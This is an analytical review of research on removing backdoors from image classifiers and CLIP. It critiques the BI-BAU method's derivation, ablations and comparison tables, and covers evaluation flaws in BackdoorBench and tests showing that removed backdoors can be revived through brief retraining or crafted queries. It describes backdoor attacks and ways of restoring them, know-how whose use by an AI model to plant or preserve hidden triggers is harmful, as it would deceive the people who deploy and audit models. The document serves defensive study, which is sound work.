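$F_u$ is the Fisher matrix of the backdoored model on the perturbed images, so it identifies the weights the model uses to respond to them. The term equals 1 when the weights are unchanged and falls towards 0 as those weights move from their old values. Zhu and colleagues intend it to drive the weights along the backdoor's direction, so that the model forgets the backdoor more thoroughly than correct labels alone would require.

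The formula squares the shift, though, so it gives the same value for shifts in opposite directions. In the example, the three M-steps bring the inverse term down to 0.54, but an equal shift the other way, which would strengthen the backdoor, also gives 0.54. Only the cross-entropy on true labels steers the weights in the right direction. Both EWC terms also have zero gradient at the start, when $\theta=\theta_b$, so the first update comes entirely from the cross-entropy terms. After that, the inverse term amplifies the movement they began. Its effect fades once the weights are far from their old values, so it doesn't keep pushing them away indefinitely.

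### Unknown target classes, and CLIP

The version above, BI-BAU (T), needs the target class for its first term and for leaving out images that already belong to that class. The untargeted version, BI-BAU (U), uses the whole clean set and maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}} = \text{CE}\big(f_b(\tilde x),\,y\big) - \lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{kd}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{prior}},$$

so the search favours any image that the backdoored model gets wrong. This is the realistic version for a defender who has only the model and a clean set. It gives up part of Proposition 2, because an ordinary weakness of the backdoored model now raises the first term as much as the trigger does. The current model's verdict in $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ is supposed to filter out such weaknesses, but it can do so only to the extent that the current model no longer shares them.

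The conflict at the start is also stronger. While the two models are identical, $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ cancels four fifths of the first term, and its KL part opposes the rest. The cancellation is no longer exact once the weights change. The conflict evidently did no lasting harm, since the untargeted version had a lower average ASR than the targeted one on CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues also adapt the method to CLIP, which matches images with captions. They replace the cross-entropy with CLIP's own matching loss, and the dot product in the prior with the squared difference between the perturbed and clean image features. The distillation term now compares the similarities between all the images and captions in a batch. The M-step updates only the image encoder. As printed, the search for perturbations minimises the matching loss between each perturbed image and its own caption, which would improve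 the match instead of attacking it. Presumably the caption should describe the target class, or the sign should be reversed.

Zhu and colleagues repaired backdoored CLIP models with 50,000 image-caption pairs. CleanCLIP, an earlier CLIP defence, left an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.12% against BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. They report that BI-BAU reduced ASR to a low level against both BadCLIP and BadNets, with some loss of clean accuracy.

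### Departures from textbook EM

A textbook E-step produces a distribution over the hidden images. BI-BAU's produces one perturbed image per clean image, by projected gradient descent. The difference matters because a point estimate changes the problem. Gao, Castellanos and colleagues distinguish between two objectives:

$$\text{MAP}_\theta:\ \max_\theta\,\log p(\theta\mid y),\qquad \text{MAP}_{\theta,x}:\ \max_{\theta,\,x}\,\log p(\theta,x\mid y).$$

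Zhu and colleagues derive BI-BAU from $\text{MAP}_\theta$, which looks for parameters that do well across all plausible sources. But BI-BAU alternately improves one point $\tilde x$ and the weights, which is a way of solving $\text{MAP}_{\theta,x}$, the search for the single best pair of parameters and source. The guarantee that $\log p(\theta\mid y)$ never falls doesn't carry over. For a continuous image, a $q$ concentrated on one point is infinitely far from any spread-out posterior in KL divergence, so the lower bound is useless.

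*DeepGEM* gives reasons to prefer the full distribution. With only one receiver, an earthquake anywhere on a ring around it would produce the same arrival time, and a point estimate has to pick one place on the ring. The search in the joint problem also tends to get stuck in bad local optima. In simulations with 20 receivers and 9, 25 or 49 earthquakes, Gao, Castellanos and colleagues recovered the speed of waves through the rock more accurately with $\text{MAP}_\theta$ than with $\text{MAP}_{\theta,x}$ every time. They represented the distribution with a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into samples and can compute each sample's probability. They then averaged the M-step over those samples. *Fast Diffusion EM* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, for a similar purpose in deblurring.

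Qiao and colleagues found that a backdoor planted with a single patch also responds to a family of patches around the planted one, and they trained a generator to cover that family. In EM terms, the generator is close to a proper $q$. BI-BAU instead gets some variety by computing a new perturbation for every image and repeating the search as the weights change. It is an open question whether this covers the family as well as sampling would.

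The shortcut saves computation, which is a good reason to use it. *DeepGEM* took about an hour on one graphics processor to deblur a 64-by-64-pixel picture, and about six hours for each earthquake model. A defender with a 5% clean set from CIFAR-10 has 2,500 images to process.

The losses depart from the theory too. In a real MAP problem, the likelihood and priors are probabilities, and their relative weights follow from the model. BI-BAU's terms are penalties that Zhu and colleagues designed to encode their two propositions and weighted by hand. Some of them don't fit the roles they have in the derivation:

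- The derivation writes the prior on perturbed images as $p(\tilde x\mid\theta)$, and $\ell_{\text{prior}}$ does depend on the current weights. The M-step should then include it, but the derivation drops it as though it were constant. *DeepGEM* avoids the problem by using a prior on sources that doesn't involve the forward model.
- The supposed prior on the weights includes $F_u$, which depends on the perturbed images. A prior shouldn't depend on the hidden variables that the E-step has just estimated.
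- The EWC term does correspond to a proper kind of prior, a bell curve centred on the backdoored weights. The inverse term doesn't, because its penalty levels off as the weights move away, so it never makes extremely distant weights improbable.

The losses can still work, but BI-BAU is best understood as alternating optimisation with a well-motivated set of penalties. The EM derivation explains why the method has two steps and which kinds of term belong in each. Evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

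### Which terms do the work

Zhu and colleagues tested the terms in two groups on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Group A contains the distillation and EWC terms, which are meant to preserve accuracy. Group B contains the feature-direction prior and the inverse EWC term, which are meant to remove the backdoor. The table gives percentages averaged over BadNets, Refool, IAD and ISSBA. R-ASR and Q-ASR measure attack success after attempts to restore the backdoor.

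| Configuration | CA | ASR | R-ASR | Q-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 | 32.82 |
| With group A | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 | 41.00 |
| With group B | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 | 2.85 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 | 2.07 |

Plain adversarial training removes little of the backdoor as measured by R-ASR, although it looks nearly adequate by ASR alone, with most of the remaining attack success coming from BadNets. Group B accounts for nearly all of the reduction in R-ASR, cutting it from 65.67% to 6.82%, but lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Adding group A recovers 3.3 of those points and lowers R-ASR slightly further.

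Using group A without group B gives worse results than using neither group on every measure except clean accuracy. With ISSBA, for example, it gave an ASR of 0.00% but an R-ASR of 98.90%. EWC keeps the weights close to those of the backdoored model, and without a term to counteract this, the repair seems to hide the backdoor instead of removing it.

These results support the idea behind Proposition 1, that a lasting repair has to move the weights against the backdoor and not just correct the outputs. They don't show which part of group B is responsible, because Zhu and colleagues always switched the feature-direction prior and the inverse EWC term on or off together. The prior changes the perturbed images, while the inverse EWC term changes the weight update. The inverse term could account for most of the effect by rewarding distance from the backdoored weights. If so, adding it to SAU, or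 even to plain adversarial training, might give much of the same protection.

The ablation also doesn't measure any gain from EM. All four configurations use the same procedure, alternating between generating one perturbed image per clean image and updating the weights, and differ in their penalties. Isolating the effect of EM would require comparing one point with many samples per image, using the same losses. The four attacks also include only one of the entangled attacks, Refool, and omit SIG and Narcissus, for which the balance between the two groups is presumably most delicate.

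### Settings chosen by attack

For every attack, the search uses projected gradient descent with 20 steps of size 2 and may change each pixel value by at most 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. That limit, about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, is half of SAU's and too small to reproduce either a BadNets square or a full-strength Blended trigger. BI-BAU therefore needs a smaller change that activates the same features, as the 0.6 did in the two-feature example.

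The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\gamma_1$ are 1 for every attack, but three other settings are not. The table includes the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks. Both leave the correct labels on some triggered training images and use a weaker trigger in training than at test time, which makes triggered and clean images harder to tell apart inside the network.

| Attack | $k$ | Preferred angle $\beta$ | EWC weight $\gamma_2$ | Learning rate |
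|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blended, WaNet, IAD, ISSBA | 0.8 | 108° | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Refool | 0.4 | 144° | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| SIG, Narcissus, Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch | 0.2 | 162° | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

For the harder attacks, the perturbations may damage the image's own features more, the protection for clean classification is a hundred times weaker, and the weights are updated five times as fast. Each change makes sense for an entangled backdoor, but a defender with only a suspect model and a clean set doesn't know which row of the table applies. The untargeted version removes the need to know the target class, but the defender still needs to know which row to use.

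This weakens the claim that BI-BAU works across all these attacks, since Zhu and colleagues report no results using the same settings for every attack. Their experiments with $k$ vary only one of the three settings. Using the aggressive row throughout might still remove the easier backdoors, with some unmeasured loss of clean accuracy. Using the gentle row throughout would keep more accuracy but might leave Narcissus in place. A defender can't tune between the two by trial and error because they have no trigger to test with.

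Computation time is less of an obstacle. For 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, BI-BAU took 418 seconds with a ResNet-18 and 947 seconds with CLIP's much larger image network, compared with 308 and 578 seconds for what Zhu and colleagues call "standard training". They presumably mean standard adversarial training, since training without a search for perturbations would be many times faster. Trying all three rows of the table would take about 21 minutes on the ResNet-18.

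## Clean accuracy and attack success, method against method

Zhu and colleagues compared BI-BAU with eight other defences on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the eight attacks described at the start. Each defence had 2,500 clean images. Most attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, but SIG poisoned 2.5% and Narcissus only 0.05% (25 images).

Four of the competitors are pruning methods, which switch off the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. ANP prunes neurons that cause errors on clean images when their weights change slightly, and EP prunes neurons whose activity has an unusual distribution. RNP makes the model forget the clean images and relearn them, then prunes the neurons that aren't needed for relearning. CLP uses no images and prunes the channels (groups of neurons that compute one feature) whose output can change most sharply with their input.

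The table gives percentages. The first two columns average all eight attacks, and the last averages the six attacks other than SIG and Narcissus.

| Defence | CA | ASR | ASR on SIG | ASR on Narcissus | ASR on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.91 | 99.64 | 99.44 | 99.78 | 99.65 |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.17 | 28.06 | 99.57 | 80.88 | 7.34 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.12 | 16.83 | 83.26 | 1.44 | 8.33 |
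| ANP | 85.81 | 15.30 | 11.95 | 97.52 | 2.17 |
| EP | 88.02 | 51.53 | 93.88 | 99.98 | 36.40 |
| RNP | 86.64 | 23.30 | 71.91 | 99.48 | 2.51 |
| CLP | 70.35 | 55.13 | 99.66 | 52.84 | 48.09 |
| I-BAU | 86.78 | 33.77 | 93.62 | 99.68 | 12.82 |
| SAU | 83.82 | 9.96 | 35.22 | 10.30 | 5.70 |
| BI-BAU (T) | 85.57 | 4.80 | 6.26 | 15.08 | 2.85 |
| BI-BAU (U) | 85.60 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 2.24 | 1.43 |

The untargeted version of BI-BAU had the lowest average ASR by a wide margin. It lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy on average, compared with 6.1 for SAU and 3.1 for I-BAU.

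Most of that margin comes from SIG and Narcissus, which account for 92% of RNP's total ASR, 89% of ANP's and 72% of I-BAU's. On the other six attacks, ANP and RNP came within about a point of BI-BAU (U) on ASR, and RNP kept more clean accuracy, 88.6% against 87.4%. ANP did better than BI-BAU (U) on both measures against Refool, even though Refool is an entangled attack. On these figures, a defender facing only those six attacks would have little reason to prefer BI-BAU to RNP.

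Most of BI-BAU's accuracy loss also occurs on the two hard attacks. The untargeted version lost 10.5 points on SIG and 8.9 on Narcissus, but only 2.6 on average elsewhere. For these two attacks, Zhu and colleagues gave BI-BAU more aggressive settings, which a defender wouldn't know to choose.

In Zhu and colleagues' table, only BI-BAU did well against both SIG and Narcissus, but their claim that all the other methods largely fail against these attacks is too strong. BTI-DBF had an ASR of 1.44% on Narcissus with a clean accuracy of 85.78%, beating BI-BAU (U) on both measures. Their discussion gives BTI-DBF's ASR on Narcissus as 80.88%, but in the table that figure belongs to Neural Cleanse. SAU also had a lower ASR on Narcissus than BI-BAU (T), and ANP reduced the ASR of SIG to 11.95%.

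The table gives one figure per test, with no range over repeated runs, and some of the results are unstable. Zhu and colleagues report a second set of results for several of these defences, partly from new runs. BTI-DBF's ASR on Blended is 5.60% in the first set and 82.60% in the second, which alone would raise its average in the table from 16.83% to 26.46%. BI-BAU (U)'s ASR on Narcissus rose from 2.24% to 9.86%. The second set adds Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and over all ten attacks the average ASR was 3.91% for BI-BAU (U), 10.83% for SAU and 17.07% for ANP. BI-BAU kept its lead, but a difference of a few points between two methods on one attack is weak evidence that one is better.

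### Tiny-ImageNet, GTSRB and a transformer

On Tiny-ImageNet, however, BTI-DBF did better than BI-BAU. The next table shows averages over the same eight attacks for a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, and over seven of them (all but Narcissus) for a VGG19 on GTSRB. It omits EP and CLP, which left average ASRs above 37% on both datasets.

| Defence | Tiny-ImageNet CA | Tiny-ImageNet ASR | GTSRB CA | GTSRB ASR |
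|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.20 | 99.35 | 96.66 | 86.80 |
| Neural Cleanse | 44.38 | 21.51 | 96.32 | 41.37 |
| BTI-DBF | 41.15 | 1.40 | 97.15 | 6.91 |
| ANP | 44.85 | 37.23 | 95.99 | 12.06 |
| RNP | 40.98 | 15.89 | 92.40 | 10.34 |
| I-BAU | 37.00 | 46.45 | 95.61 | 39.93 |
| SAU | 37.84 | 21.96 | 94.88 | 12.10 |
| BI-BAU (T) | 34.61 | 5.75 | 93.86 | 13.36 |
| BI-BAU (U) | 41.07 | 4.39 | 93.87 | 3.53 |

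For BI-BAU (U) on Tiny-ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 39.78% and an average attack success rate of 1.90%, which do not match their eight individual results. The table uses the averages of those results, 41.07% and 4.39%. BTI-DBF does better than either pair, though its lead in clean accuracy is small if the recalculated figure is right. Its lead is clearer in the second set of Tiny-ImageNet results, which covers ten attacks, at 39.97% and 2.44% against 36.29% and 4.44%.

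SIG was again the hardest attack on Tiny-ImageNet. Every defence except BTI-DBF and the two versions of BI-BAU left its ASR above 84%. BTI-DBF cut it to 11.01%, compared with 83.26% on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and they still describe all the other methods as performing poorly or failing on SIG.

On GTSRB, BI-BAU (U) had a lower average ASR than BTI-DBF only because of SIG, where its ASR was 17.88% and BTI-DBF's was 45.58%. Over the other six attacks, BTI-DBF averaged an ASR of 0.47% and a clean accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 1.14% and 94.5% for BI-BAU (U). BI-BAU (T) failed on Blended, one of the easier attacks, with an ASR of 67.77%, even though this version is given the target class.

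Trigger inversion looks better in these results than in REFINE, which concludes that defences shouldn't depend on it. BTI-DBF's CA and ASR were competitive with BI-BAU's on two of the three datasets, even though BTI-DBF often recovers something other than the planted trigger.

I-BAU did worst on Tiny-ImageNet relative to the clean accuracy it lost. Accuracy fell by ten points, and the average ASR was still 46%. I-BAU failed there against BadNets (38.86% ASR) and WaNet (78.70%), among others, so entanglement can't be the only cause of its failures.

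Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They took the image network from CLIP, added a classification layer, and trained the whole model for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Over ten attacks, BI-BAU (T) reduced the average ASR from 85.37% to 2.94% and clean accuracy from 95.17% to 89.47%. BI-BAU (U) ended with an ASR of 5.40% and clean accuracy of 87.11%, so knowing the target class helped in this test.

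BI-BAU substantially reduced clean accuracy for some attacks, although they conclude that it worked without doing so. On Blended, BI-BAU (U) reduced clean accuracy from 95.32% to 73.03%, and on SIG, BI-BAU (T) reduced it from 94.83% to 72.30%. They ran none of the other defences on the transformer, so it is unclear whether a simpler method would have kept more accuracy.

### The deliberately entangled backdoors

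The two attacks that Zhu and colleagues designed against BI-BAU raised its accuracy cost sharply but did not keep the backdoor in place:

| Attack | CA before | ASR before | CA after BI-BAU (U) | ASR after BI-BAU (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Adaptive-Blend | 92.46 | 81.40 | 74.76 | 2.30 |
| Enhanced Adaptive-Patch | 92.26 | 92.20 | 74.75 | 9.60 |

Clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points on average against the attacks with extra entanglement, compared with 7.8 and 10.3 points against the ordinary versions, so the entanglement roughly doubled the loss. Zhu and colleagues call this a moderate reduction, but the model's error rate on clean images rises from about 8% to 25%. An attacker might be content with that, since the defender has to choose between a backdoored classifier and a much less accurate one.

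This test also lacks a comparison. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for SAU or BTI-DBF, which might have lost less accuracy or left the backdoor working.

### Why papers disagree about Blended

For I-BAU on CIFAR-10 with the Blended trigger, Zeng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 12.96%, while Zhu and colleagues report 46.40%. For Neural Cleanse, Zeng and colleagues report the higher rate, 33.96% against 0.00%. Wei and colleagues report a third pair of figures from their tests of SAU, and the three set-ups have little in common.

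| | Zeng and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | simplified VGG | ResNet-18 variant | ResNet-18 |
| Poisoned training images | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Clean set | 5,000 images | 2,500 images | 2,500 images |
| When I-BAU stops | when CA falls to about the best rival's level | BackdoorBench's default | not stated |
| CA / ASR, no defence | 84.8 / 99.8 | 93.7 / 99.6 | 91.0 / 100.0 |
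| CA / ASR, Neural Cleanse | 83.1 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 99.6 | 90.6 / 0.0 |
| CA / ASR, I-BAU | 82.3 / 13.0 | 88.4 / 35.9 | 90.0 / 46.4 |

The outlier test probably explains much of the disagreement about Neural Cleanse. The test flagged no class in Wei and colleagues' Blended model, so Neural Cleanse left that model unchanged. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, Neural Cleanse changed every model's clean accuracy at least slightly, even for SIG, an attack it did not weaken. Either Zhu and colleagues repaired every model regardless of the test result, or the test flagged at least one class in every model.

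Chance also affects these results. In *TARE*, an audit of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026; not the Xu and colleagues who proposed BTI-DBF) ran Neural Cleanse on eleven BadNets models that differed only in their random seed. The defence reduced ASR to 5% or less on eight of them. On Blended, it did so in fewer than half the runs, so Zhu and colleagues' 0.00% may be luck.

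I-BAU's figures are harder to explain. The poisoning rate seems to have too small an effect to account for them, since reducing it from 20% to 5% in Zeng and colleagues' own tests raised I-BAU's ASR by only six points. Halving the clean set from 5,000 images to 2,500 raised ASR by less than four points. But both tests used the Trojan watermark, which I-BAU removes easily, and Blended may be more sensitive to these changes.

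The stopping rule is a more plausible explanation. Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU until it had lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' run it lost only one point, so it may have stopped too early. Xu and colleagues allowed 100 epochs for recovery in BackdoorBench's framework, and judging by how they mark failures, I-BAU reduced Blended's ASR to 5% or less in at least half of their runs. However, in Wei and colleagues' result, I-BAU lost 5.3 points and still left an ASR of 35.9%, which is evidence against this explanation.

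The networks and the training that installed the backdoor also differ. That training lasted 50 epochs for Zeng and colleagues and 200 for Zhu and colleagues. No one has varied these factors one at a time for I-BAU on Blended. The gap is even larger on GTSRB, where Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 5.01% after 100 rounds and Zhu and colleagues report 68.48%. The low figures come from the researchers who proposed I-BAU, and the high ones from researchers who used it as a baseline for their own method. Neither group had much reason to look for settings that would improve its rivals' results.

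Even a simple defence like fine-tuning gives very different results in different code. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BadNets models in BackdoorBench, with 10% of images poisoned, and in their own set-up, with 5% poisoned and a slightly different network. The remaining ASR was 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 37% in their set-up. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that fine-tuning works better at 10% poisoning than at 5%.

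In another experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule for lowering the learning rate while the backdoored model trains. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs with the usual schedule, but in only 15 when the learning rate never fell. A table that lists only the attack, dataset and defence therefore omits training details that can determine whether the defence works.

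### What a defence costs a model with no backdoor

In all these comparisons, the accuracy cost is the difference between the backdoored model and the purified one. But a defence may reduce the accuracy of any model it is applied to, whether or not there is a backdoor to remove. To measure this, Xu and colleagues train a never-poisoned twin, with the same network, training schedule and random seed as the backdoored model, and apply the same defence to both. Write $Q$ for clean accuracy, $D$ for the defence, $\theta_{\text{bd}}$ for the backdoored model and $\theta_{\text{twin}}$ for its twin. The two costs are then

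$$c_{\text{reported}} = Q(\theta_{\text{bd}}) - Q(D(\theta_{\text{bd}})),\qquad c_{\text{twin}} = Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(D(\theta_{\text{twin}})).$$

They call the second cost the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts from the scale's reading. (BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had up to ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues used only twins whose ASR stayed below 5%.)

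The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Each average covers eleven seeds, except the one for Neural Cleanse, which covers only the eight on which it removed the backdoor.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
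| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU lowered accuracy more in the twins, which had no backdoor, than in the backdoored models. The twins started about two points more accurate, but the gap shrank to 0.76 points after SAU and 0.21 after I-BAU. This suggests that the accuracy loss comes mainly from training on perturbed images.

For I-BAU, subtracting the twin's accuracy loss from the backdoored model's leaves −1.85 points. Xu and colleagues don't interpret this difference as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the backdoored model's lower starting accuracy also affects how much it loses under a defence. Their experiments can't separate the two effects.

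The twin's loss matters in practice because a cautious defender would also run the defence on healthy models. If a share $p$ of downloaded models have backdoors, the expected cost per model is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}} + p\,c_{\text{reported}}.$$

If one model in ten is backdoored, the BadNets figures above imply a loss of 5.5 points per model with I-BAU and 0.2 with fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is a poor defence against many other attacks. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 tests on Blended, Refool and two other attacks.

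The twins also exposed a flaw in BackdoorBench. For WaNet, IAD and a third attack, BPP, its default configuration first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100, when training ends, so the backdoored models are under-trained. Many defences include some ordinary training on clean images, which makes up part of the shortfall, so the defence seems to improve the model. On WaNet's twins, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised clean accuracy by 1.84 points on average. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. When they used the faulty schedule for BadNets, a small loss in clean accuracy became a gain of 2.08 points.

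BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating does not show this, because it counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero. Some published claims also depend on the flaw. The paper on TSBD, another defence, reports a higher average clean accuracy than that of the undefended models, 91.70% against 91.34%. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on never-poisoned twins of the WaNet models, clean accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 2.59 with the corrected one. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two based a claim of no accuracy loss mainly on the under-trained models.

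The flaw probably affects SAU's original results too. Wei and colleagues reported that SAU lost almost no accuracy on WaNet and IAD (0.1 and 0.4 points) and between 2.1 and 2.7 points on the other five attacks. After SAU, all seven models had a clean accuracy between 90.5% and 91.7%. Xu and colleagues found that SAU brings models of this kind to about 91.4%, whatever their starting accuracy. The WaNet and IAD models lost little because they started at 91.8% and 91.5%.

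Zhu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's attacks but describe their own, longer training schedule, in which the learning rate falls twice. Their IAD model also started with the highest clean accuracy of the eight. The flaw therefore doesn't seem to affect their main table. They didn't test any defence on a never-poisoned model, so it is unknown how much of BI-BAU's 4.3-point loss would occur in such a model.

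None of this changes how two defences rank on the same attack, because both start from the same backdoored model. BackdoorBench's way of choosing ANP's pruning threshold might change the ranking, though. Xu and colleagues note that it uses the ASR on test images, which a real defender can't measure. With a rule that never uses ASR, the BadNets twins lost 6.44 points of accuracy to ANP, up from 2.49. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they ran ANP with BackdoorBench's rule. If they did, their results overstate how well ANP would work for a real defender.

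### A re-run on other datasets and networks

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, without proposing a new method. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four kinds of network, and five attacks, including Blended, WaNet and Narcissus. They tested I-BAU, but not SAU or BI-BAU. They also tested BAN, which several of them had helped to develop.

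On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and NAD both severely reduced clean accuracy on every network tested. For I-BAU, this extends the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' results, where it did worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Metasift was the only defence that combined a low ASR with good clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. It works on the training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

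On CIFAR-100, NAD had the best overall balance, with clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks and an ASR of about 25%. Narcissus was again the hardest attack to defend against, because the defences that reduced its ASR most also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. The best compromise came from a defence that has to control training, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

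The literature review helps explain why such failures took years to appear. More than 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Few discussed how the defence affects a model with no backdoor, although Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report this. BI-BAU's evaluation is better than most by these standards because it includes clean-label and adaptive attacks, but its image-classification tests all use 32-by-32-pixel images or the CIFAR-10 transformer.

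### Computing time

Zhu and colleagues report that BI-BAU took 36% longer than "standard training" with a ResNet-18 (418 seconds against 308) and 64% longer with CLIP's image network. They also report that it is slightly slower than SAU and I-BAU with the same fine-tuning settings, because its search for perturbations takes more steps.

Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF were the slowest of the defences timed, because both have to reconstruct a trigger before repairing the model. The pruning methods were the fastest. One of them, CLP, needed only about two seconds, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other method.

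These times are not comparable with the 6.82 seconds that Zeng and colleagues report for I-BAU, which is how long ASR took to fall below 20% rather than the time for a fixed number of epochs. Both methods are fast enough to be practical for a small classifier, but larger images and networks take longer. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 runs, or about an hour and a half per run, excluding Neural Cleanse and every run that timed out.

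## Whether a removed backdoor can be brought back

ASR measures whether the original trigger works on the purified model, not how small a change would make it work again. In the two-feature example used to explain BI-BAU, three training steps make the score negative for an image with the full trigger. The attack then fails on that image, but most of the weight on the trigger remains.

Suppose someone retrains this model on the triggered image with the attacker's label, in gradient steps of size 1. They do the same to a model that never had a backdoor, with a weight of −2.47 on the ordinary evidence and 0 on the trigger. The scores with the full trigger are:

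| Retraining steps | Purified model | Never-backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | −2.47 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.68 |

One step of retraining restores the backdoor in the purified model, but a model that never had a backdoor still doesn't respond to the trigger. After two steps, the clean model responds too, because the retraining has taught it the backdoor. Retraining can therefore reveal a remnant of a removed backdoor, but only if it is too brief to teach the trigger to a clean model.

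### Retraining and queries

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two tests behind R-ASR and Q-ASR. The retraining test assumes that the tester can change the purified model's weights and has a few triggered images with the attacker's label. R-ASR is the attack success rate after briefly training the model on these images mixed with clean ones.

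They applied the test to purified models and to two controls. One never had a backdoor. The other is a backdoored model fine-tuned on images that carry the real trigger and their true labels, which shows how well a repair can work when the trigger is known. The table gives ASR (%) before and after retraining for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. "Label-consistent" is a clean-label attack, and PAM is a defence from the same paper.

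| Model | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Real trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100.0 | 5.8 → 100.0 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100.0 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100.0 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
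| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

Before retraining, these models had similar attack success rates (ASRs). On the Blended attack, the model treated with BTI-DBF had a lower ASR than the model that never had a backdoor, but retraining raised its ASR to 99.8%.

Retraining is unrealistic as an attack, as Min and colleagues accept, because someone who can change the weights could also plant a new backdoor. But a user could plausibly do something similar by accident, by fine-tuning the purified model on new data that contains a few triggered images.

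In the query test, the attacker knows the trigger but can only submit images and see the model's outputs. The attacker takes images that already carry the trigger and adds a different faint perturbation to each. Q-ASR is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the perturbations raised attack success on purified models by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on images without the trigger.

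However, Min and colleagues designed the perturbations using a retrained copy of the purified model, which an attacker limited to queries wouldn't have. When they tried perturbations designed for one defence on models repaired by other defences, the average success rate was 32.1%, which is probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve.

### Path-Aware Minimization

To explain why the real trigger gives a more lasting repair, Min and colleagues looked at the models on a straight line between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the purified weights $W$:

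$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W.$$

Models on the straight line between the two sets of weights are mixtures of the purified model ($t=1$) and the backdoored one ($t=0$). For the ordinary defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% at points on the half of the line nearer the backdoored model. For the model repaired with the real trigger, ASR stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. The paper concludes that ordinary defences stop at the first weights with a low ASR, which are still close to the backdoored model along this line. This evidence is only suggestive, because retraining doesn't have to follow a straight line.

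Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to move the weights further. It starts from BTI-DBF's recovered triggers, stamps them on clean images with their true labels, and adds ordinary clean images. It then solves

$$\min_W\ \mathbb E\left[\ell\left(f\Big(x;\ W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}\Big),\,y\right)\right].$$

At each step, the defender moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. The model therefore has to classify the images correctly even after a partial return to the backdoor. (The procedure starts at $W=W_0$, where the direction is undefined, and the published algorithm doesn't say how to take the first step.)

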